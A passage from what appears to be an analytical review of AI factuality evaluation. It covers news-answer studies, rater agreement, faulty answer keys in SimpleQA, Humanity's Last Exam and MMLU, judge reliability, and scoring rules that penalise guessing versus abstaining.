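The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger study with professional raters, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. All the broadcasters used the same 30 questions based on real searches, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump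 calculate the tariffs?"

The journalists didn't know which assistant had written an answer. They rated the answer's accuracy (with a separate question on direct quotes) and sourcing, how well it separated fact from opinion, whether it added any slant to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context. For each criterion they chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, given the facts on the day of the answer.

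| Significant issue | All answers | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Direct quotes (answers with quotes only) | 12% | 2% | 25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |

Many of the accuracy errors were out-of-date facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

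The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing or context but no false statement, so it is not a hallucination rate. Without Gemini, it would be about 34%. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. The prompts may have contributed to this, because each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini often attributed claims to the broadcaster without a matching link. The four assistants differed little on accuracy alone, with significant issues in 18 to 22% of their answers.

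The spread between broadcasters is a bigger problem. Each rated about 120 of these answers, so if the true rate had been 45% for all of them, chance would have kept most within about 9 points of that figure. Real differences between languages could explain the wider spread, but so could differences in how strictly the journalists rated. The EBU gave them written and video instructions with worked examples, but its methodology doesn't describe a second, independent rating of the same answers, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Project teams checked every significant issue that a journalist reported, which would remove false alarms but wouldn't find errors that the journalist had missed. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants use their reporting.

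The BBC had run a similar study on answers from December 2024. Between that study and the newer one, the share of BBC-rated answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. With samples of 362 and 237 answers, the drop in accuracy issues could be due to chance. The newer questions were also less likely to be about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants.

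The assistants have changed a great deal since then, so these figures shouldn't be used to describe current ones. But the EBU was still citing them in its call for regulation in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Cost, screening and hidden control items

Xu and colleagues' experts received $3.25 per question and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each. At that rate, three ratings for each of 1,000 questions would cost $9,750 and take 750 to 1,500 hours. This is only $6.50 to $13 an hour, so a similar project could easily cost several times more.

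Evaluators therefore want to find unsuitable raters before paying for thousands of ratings. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), a study of translation errors, trained applicants, tested them on 100 examples, and rejected anyone who scored below 95%. A second professional later repeated a tenth of the work without seeing the first labels.

To catch raters who pass an entrance exam but stop paying attention later, evaluators mix in control items, whose right verdict they already know, without telling the raters which they are. Using more control items better separates accurate raters from inaccurate ones. If raters must get eight out of ten right, someone with the 62% accuracy of *LongEval*'s Mechanical Turk workers would pass about 20% of the time, and someone with the freelancers' 90% accuracy about 93% of the time. Requiring 16 out of 20 lowers the first figure to 7% and raises the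 second to 96%. The control items should also be as subtle as the real errors, or they will only catch people who aren't reading at all.

Experts need the same check, as specialists were right about only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims from agents' research reports.

### When the raters disagree for good reasons

Careful, qualified raters still disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is therefore roughly 0.37.

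Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random, so screening physicians more strictly would have changed almost nothing.

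HealthBench also labels some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in conversations that lacked information or were ambiguously worded as in those without uncertainty. Adding the patient's age or current medication to a vague question should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation. The odds were no higher when the medicine itself was unsettled, perhaps because physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should mention the uncertainty.

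An evaluator should first find out why the raters disagree. If one of them overlooked a sentence in the source, showing it to both will settle the matter. If the claim is "The treaty took effect in 1998" and the parties applied it provisionally that year but ratified it in 1999, either rating is defensible, and the claim needs more precise wording. Some disputes will remain. A majority vote would turn them into gold labels that look as certain as the rest, and would count a model judge as wrong for siding with the minority. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as its judge, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, so some of its apparent errors are probably disputes of this kind.

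It is better to keep and report split verdicts. Suppose raters unanimously accept 80 of 100 claims, unanimously reject 10 and remain divided on the other 10 after discussion. The error rate is between 10% and 20%, depending on how many of the disputed claims count as errors, so we can't say whether a rival model with a 14% error rate on the same test is better or worse.

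## What do sets of factual questions reveal, and how sound are their answer keys?

A question with one short answer avoids many of the disputes that raters have over long replies, because a judge only has to compare the reply with the answer key. But a wrong entry in the key counts against every model that answers correctly.

### How a test set isolates a weakness

A diagnostic test set should show which kinds of question a model fails, as well as how many. This is easiest when each question tests one thing. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, includes one about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model can get this wrong because it doesn't know one of the birth dates or because it subtracts incorrectly, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which. The question "When was Ellen Terry born?" would test only whether the model knows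 her birth date.

Changing one feature of a question at a time also helps show why a model fails. To make questions harder, Cheng and colleagues turn "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" into a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Asking both versions would isolate the added step, because a model that answers only the first correctly knows where Lennon was born but fails to work out that Ono's spouse is Lennon.

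*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form families of four close variants, spread over 20 subcategories. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but they solved all four variants in a family only 85.8% of the time on average. Random errors would explain much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The five models could solve at least one variant in every family, so their failures mostly depend on the particular variant.

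The breakdown of wrong answers by type is more useful to a developer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of them, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

### Why TruthfulQA and SimpleQA lost value

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, isolates one cause of error with 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The larger models of the time generally did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned common falsehoods better. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the older benchmarks on which modern models score too high for the results to distinguish them. Its questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a high score today may partly reflect memorised answers.

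OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder test of what models remember. It has 4,326 questions about obscure facts, and a judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It quickly became an industry standard for answering without search (with search, models score almost perfectly).

SimpleQA was still hard for models when Haas and colleagues at Google found wrong answers in its key and an unbalanced choice of questions. About a third of the questions ask for a date and a quarter for a person's name. The set includes 119 questions, or 2.7% of the total, about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Another eight ask about Indian vehicle registration codes, and seven ask in which episode of *South Park* something happens. The team suspects that the human question writers had the wrong incentives, since they could produce dozens of questions from one good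 list. A model that had learned the founding dates of Colombian towns could gain up to 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring models in the ranking.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

The team then cut the set in stages and re-scored one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, after each stage. The score is an F1 that combines the share of all questions the model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly.

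| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Publishers that restrict AI crawlers | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance of topics and answer types | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources, other than numbers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
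| Conflicting sources, numbers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepted ranges for numbers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Questions that the leading models all solve | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The team compared embeddings to find questions with similar meanings and treated pairs with a similarity above 0.77 as near-duplicates. The question about Tipacoque was the only Colombian one in the team's examples to survive. The fourth cut dropped every question, regardless of quality, that relied on a website using a file called robots.txt to keep AI companies from using its pages. This removed 30% of the remaining questions. It also changed which facts the test covers, because obscure facts often appear on only a few sites.

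The team removed 145 questions because their sources conflicted. That is a small part of the 3,326 removals, but it is 12% of the 1,218 questions that were left after the other cuts and checked for conflicts. The team also corrected some answers instead of discarding the questions, so the share with some defect was higher. It compared the key with the original reference pages and with answers from several models that could search the web. It removed questions that were ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and numerical questions whose sources did not all fall within 5% of the key.

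Some numbers in the answer key are only approximate, but the original grading instructions required a match to the last significant figure. The key gave 2,111,578 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, so the judge marked a model's answer of 2,111,532 wrong. The new key gives each number an accepted range based on its size. Counts up to 50 must match exactly, most numbers up to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, or roughly 20 of the 1,073 questions.

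Any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now counts as the "exact number" of visitors, so a model could pass by giving the figure for a neighbouring year. Such ranges seem reasonable for a test of general recall, but would be a bad choice for testing whether a model can report figures from accounts.

### Answers that confused the grader

A correct key is not enough if the judge can't decide how a reply compares with it. To find such replies, Haas and colleagues had the original judge grade each reply ten times, at a setting that makes its output vary a lot, and read the ones with the most contradictory grades. They found four recurring patterns:

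- The reply is right but adds something or corrects the question. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model named Sri Prakasa, as in the key, but added that he stayed in office until 1950.
- The number is close. The key says that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and a model said three a minute, which makes 180.
- The model reports that it can't find the information. It failed to identify a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán and suggested that his name might be slightly different.
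- The model pushes back. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, it replied that the show never gives the number. The key says seven.

The first two patterns leave the judge unsure whether the reply is correct, and the other two leave it unsure whether the reply is an attempt. That matters because the F1 treats a wrong answer and an abstention differently. The new instructions tell the judge to grade only the part that answers the question. A reply that lists several candidates counts as not attempted unless it commits to one, so a model can't gain by naming every possibility.

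If *Severance* really doesn't state the number, the model has corrected a faulty question, but the best grade its reply can get is still "not attempted".

### Keeping the questions that models fail

Cleaning made the test easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had risen by 4.4 points once the team had removed the conflicting sources and added the ranges. To leave room for improvement, the team discarded 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly. It had also favoured hard questions earlier. When several questions shared a source page or resembled one another, it preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

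This leaves more room for scores to improve, but it selects questions that are hard for those three models in particular. A question that GPT-4o knew was more likely to be removed than one that only some other model knew. As a result, GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while GPT-5 scored 1.8 points higher and o4-mini 2.9 points higher. GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4 therefore grew from about 18 points to 24, although neither model had changed.

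The filter may not be the only reason, because balancing the topics and removing whole websites also changed the mix of questions. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, which might have been expected to fall similarly, barely changed (+0.5 and −1.4). Still, it is somewhat unfair to compare a model that was used to select the questions with one that was not. The filter also removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rivals answer correctly, so the model's F1 of 55.6 does not mean that it can answer about half of all questions on obscure facts.

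Cheng and colleagues used a fairer filter for the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, published in December 2025. They kept only questions that each of five open-weight models failed, then ranked proprietary models, none of which had been used for filtering. The filter for their search questions was less neutral, because it excluded those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. For one subset, the human writers also had to check that an earlier Gemini model failed even with search. If this skews the ranking, it probably does so against Google's own models.

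### A profile instead of a single score

These are the December 2025 accuracies in the suite's four settings, in percent, for five models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Supplied documents | Images | Closed-book | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
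| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Claude 4.5 Opus is clearly weak at closed-book answering, where a model must answer from memory. With search, though, it scored within three points of Grok 4, whose closed-book score was almost twice as high. A developer who always gives the model a search tool has little reason to care about its closed-book score. Low closed-book scores can also have different causes. GPT-5 mini scored lowest mainly because it declined to answer 68% of the questions, while Claude 4.5 Opus declined 14% and got more than half of all the questions wrong.

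Each reply to an image question receives two verdicts. For every question, human annotators wrote a list of facts and marked some as essential. The coverage verdict depends on whether the reply includes the essential facts, and the no-contradiction verdict depends on whether anything in the reply conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. A reply counts as accurate only if it passes both. One model's description of a mural by Kay Rosen covered all four essential facts but failed because it said that the artist's name was in white text when it is in black.

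Grok 4 and GPT-5 had similar coverage of the important facts on these questions, at 57.8% and 59.9%, but 64.7% of GPT-5's replies were free of contradictions, compared with 32.0% of Grok 4's. Grok 4's accuracy of 25.7% alone would not show that it differed from GPT-5 more in contradictions than in missing facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly equal accuracy, but Gemini covered more of the facts and GPT-5 contradicted them less often.

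### How good are the FACTS judges?

The judge for the image questions agreed with human annotators less on coverage (macro F1 72.3) than on contradictions (78.2). On coverage, it flagged 82.6% of the replies that annotators found incomplete but passed only 64.2% of those they found complete enough.

If the judge were that strict with every model, even perfect replies would score only 64.2% on coverage. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7%, so the judge was probably more lenient with these models than with the replies in the validation sample. The published figures don't show how lenient it was with the other models, so a gap of two or three points between models on this part of the suite means very little.

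The judges for supplied documents are weaker. They have to decide whether every claim in a long reply is grounded, and a single unsupported claim fails it. Cheng and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and prompt on 320 replies that people had rated, and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with macro F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2. Their precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught, of 68 | Grounded replies wrongly rejected, of 252 |
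|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Plain accuracy is misleading here, because a judge that accepted every reply would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either of these judges did (76% and 72%). Most of GPT-5's rejections were mistaken, and so were most of Gemini's. The average over two such judges can still rank models that are far apart, but it can't show that a particular reply is ungrounded.

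The judges also reject replies that avoid error by being vague. Asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, a model could say that the company "faced challenges". Any report of falling revenue would support that answer, but it is too vague to be useful, so the suite counts it as inaccurate.

The closed-book part has the most carefully checked answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed each answer using search. Three people then checked it against the web and had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed it. They discarded or corrected questions with disputed answers.

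### Humanity's Last Exam

Difficulty filters also let through questions with wrong answer keys, which was a serious problem for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released this set of expert-level questions in January 2025. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong key easily meets that condition, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

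According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), about 13,000 of some 70,000 submissions passed this filter. If 5% of the submissions (3,500) had a wrong answer key and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the remaining questions. Human reviewers would then have to find them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy.

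The makers of Humanity's Last Exam offered rewards for finding errors and removed those that people had correctly flagged by March 2025, but many remained. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

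The makers responded by checking a health-focused subset themselves. They put the rate at 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's approach. They also argued that experts often disagree about questions this difficult. That is true, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench verdicts, but it is a poor defence of an exam that accepts only one answer. Such an exam shouldn't include questions on which experts are split, whichever side is right. The makers later started a version that they update regularly.

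### What repairing the key changed

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by a team at Alibaba, covers all 2,500 questions. The team had outside experts review each question, its answer and its worked solution, and compared the answer key with eight attempts by each of several models. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts then independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and a third chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 that the team couldn't settle.

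One repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was what share of the words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer key gave slightly less than 1, because hardware introduces tiny rounding differences. In theory the answer is exactly 1, but a model that answered 1 lost the point before the repair.

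Many of these repairs concern only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the counts don't mean that three quarters of the exam was wrong. Judging by the published results, the wording or answer changed in about a quarter of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 10.0 points on the full text-only set, and the figures for most of the other models give the same share.

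| Model | Original HLE | Repaired HLE | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The order of the models stayed the same, but some of the gaps shrank. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 to 4.9 points. The faulty key did little harm here for choosing the best model, but as a measure of expert knowledge the scores were off by 8 to 12 points.

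The repaired scores may be somewhat too high. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the changed questions right after the repair but, judging by the table, only about 24% of the others. Repaired questions shouldn't be so much easier. One likely reason is that auditors notice a wrong key most readily when several models agree on a different answer, so they mostly find errors in questions that models can solve. The models' answers may also have influenced some of the repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

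Among the questions that failed the first review, the experts found 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't decide whether most of the answers were right. The models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on average after the experts repaired a faulty question, so an evaluator could use low confidence to decide which questions to check first.

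### Why a wrong key matters most near the ceiling

MMLU (2020) is a much older exam, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of them by hand in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error. In virology the figure was 57%, and a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. They released their corrected labels as MMLU-Redux. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, later helped create HLE because MMLU had become too easy for models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which describes HLE, reports that models score above 90% on MMLU.

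At that level, errors in the key can outnumber the model's own. Let ε be the share of questions with a faulty key, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m the chance that its answer matches a faulty key:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,m$$

With ε at 6.5% and m at zero, three models would have these results:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Share of apparent errors due to the key |
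|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.8% | 12% |
| 92% | 86.0% | 46% |
| 98% | 91.6% | 78% |

The best of these models makes a quarter as many real mistakes as the one with 92%, but when scored against the answer key it appears to make more than half as many. Most of its answers that are marked wrong reflect errors in the key, so they are a poor guide to what the model doesn't know.

The formula also implies a limit on how high a model can score without having learned the answer key. A model that knew every correct answer would score 93.5%, plus about 1.6 points if it matched a quarter of the faulty keys by chance, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. A score well above 95% would suggest that the model had learned the published key, including its mistakes, and the easiest way to raise the score further would be to memorise more of the key.

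HLE is nearing this problem. In September 2026 its makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it. If 5% of the new keys were still wrong and the model answered those questions correctly, they would account for 50 of its 198 apparent mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores on the new set aren't comparable with those on the full exam, partly because the new set includes 272 image questions. It also reports separate results for the set's 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, which makes the set more useful for diagnosis.

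Experts can find such errors with the least work by rechecking the questions that all the best models fail, starting with those on which the models give the same answer. *TRUE* used its metrics in a similar way and found that nearly half of the hardest cases had a wrong label. But this method only finds errors that lower scores. To find wrong keys that the models have learned to match, experts also have to check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

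## Do the usual scores reward guessing?

Most tests give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards models for bluffing. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Most tests would have scored those guesses no lower than "I don't know", and a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

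The general argument is just as short. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right:

$$\text{expected score of a guess} = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p \qquad \text{score of an abstention} = 0$$

Guessing never lowers the expected score, since p can't be negative, and raises it whenever p is above zero. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

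Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks are scored. Nine, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its grading instructions may still put an abstention below a "fair" answer that contains a hallucination. (SimpleQA isn't among the ten, but its F1 rewards guessing the same way F1@K does.) The researchers think one more hallucination benchmark would change little while developers compete on existing benchmarks, so they want to change how those are scored.

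The paper's argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it contributes to hallucination in practice. It also explains only why false answers persist. False answers first arise when a model learns from text in which many facts are rare. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers could later train the model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks give them a reason not to.

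### The penalty rule

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a tester wants the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold t. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at t/(1 − t) points, with one point for a right answer and zero for an abstention. Answering then pays if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

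For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but under its own formula, a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and one of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

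Some exams deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students know this rule before they start, and Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty and the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt too.

### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis applied a penalty for wrong answers to a large test of closed-book knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 wrote the test's 6,000 short questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the key is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is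 partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The headline score is the Omniscience Index:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. Here are two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
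|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Index | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 50% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 9% |

Accuracy puts A ahead because of five extra right answers, which came with 45 extra wrong ones. The index puts B far ahead.

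Only three of the 36 models in the original test had an index above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and Grok 4 about 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the highest index, 4.8, because it answered only about 31% incorrectly.

### Three denominators

Any of the last three rows in the table could be published as a "hallucination rate". Jackson and colleagues use the last one:

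$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often it is wrong overall. Model A's rate is 100% even though half its answers are right.

Press accounts often present a hallucination rate as a share of all questions when it is a share of the replies that were not correct. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The same article puts the model among those that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so at most 55% of its replies were not correct. The 4.2% applies only to those replies, which makes it at most 2.3% of all questions.

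The misreading matters much more for a model that knows a lot and rarely abstains. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, showed Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead in early December 2026, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those figures is the share of all questions it got wrong, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is about 57% because that 12% is divided by only the 21% of replies that were not correct. Reporting that Claude is wrong 57% of the time would overstate its error rate almost fivefold.

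Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on that page, at 4%. It is wrong far less often than Claude Fable 5.2, but it also answers fewer questions. The third-highest score on the page is 64, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score can't be higher than that, so it gets at most about two thirds of the questions right.

These results aren't comparable with those from 2025. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones, and cut the test to 3,000 questions. It also renamed the index the Net Score.

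The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If model B learned the answers to 25 of the questions it had declined, it would still make five mistakes, but its rate would go from 5/55 (9%) to 5/30 (17%). This affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 30 questions that it now declines, or 1% of the test. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points, so its overall score would fall even though it made no more mistakes. The Net Score avoids this because each newly correct answer raises it.

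### Is one penalty right for every use?

A penalty of 1 is appropriate if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. That may be fair for a quiz, but not for a drug dose. The choice can also decide which model wins. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had level scores on the original questions, because the newer model both knew more and guessed more. Recalculating their scores with other penalties breaks the tie:

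| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Score with a penalty of 0.5 | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The newer model is better for someone who can cheaply check an answer, and the older one for someone who can't.

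Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error does in each use, but they think tailoring it this way is impractical for a general benchmark. They argue that the exact number matters less if the prompt states it, because a model can then adjust. A tester could run the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether the model declines more of them as the threshold rises. A single model could then be the best at every threshold. AA-Omniscience's prompt gives no number, so a model that answers when it is 40% sure will lose points on average without having been told the penalty. For the same reason, the last row of the table may be unfair to both Claude models, which might have abstained more if the prompt had announced a penalty of 3.

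### Models that decline too much

A model that declined every question would score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the original test, ahead of GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined every question would still score zero. However, answering would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three, so the test would discourage guessing less.

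No model in that test came close to declining every question, but small models have since done so. MiniCPM5-1B, with one billion parameters, scored −1 by declining the vast majority of questions, while comparable models scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) defends the result, arguing that abstaining, rather than guessing, is "the more honest posture". That is reasonable, but the model is of little use as a source of facts. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' results page listed its hallucination rate as 1%, the lowest of any model there. Combined with the score of −1, that rate implies that the model answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

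The larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored −12, while Qwen3.5 9B scored −53 with twice the accuracy. When MiniCPM5-2B answered, it was right only about 28% of the time. That is below the index's 50% threshold, so it still answered too often and would have scored higher by answering none of the questions.

The index penalizes a capable model for excessive caution, since the model misses a point for each answer it knows but withholds. The hallucination rate doesn't penalize this caution, so it should always be reported with the accuracy and the share of questions attempted.

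### Long answers and agents

A model that guesses on short questions may behave differently when it chooses what to write about. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version on three long-answer tests without web access, while GPT-5's rate on AA-Omniscience was 81%. Much of this gap comes from differences between the tests, so a model's rate on one kind can't be used to predict its rate on the other. In a long answer, a model can leave out whatever it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience asks for one particular fact per question, uses questions chosen to be hard, and calculates its rate only over the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

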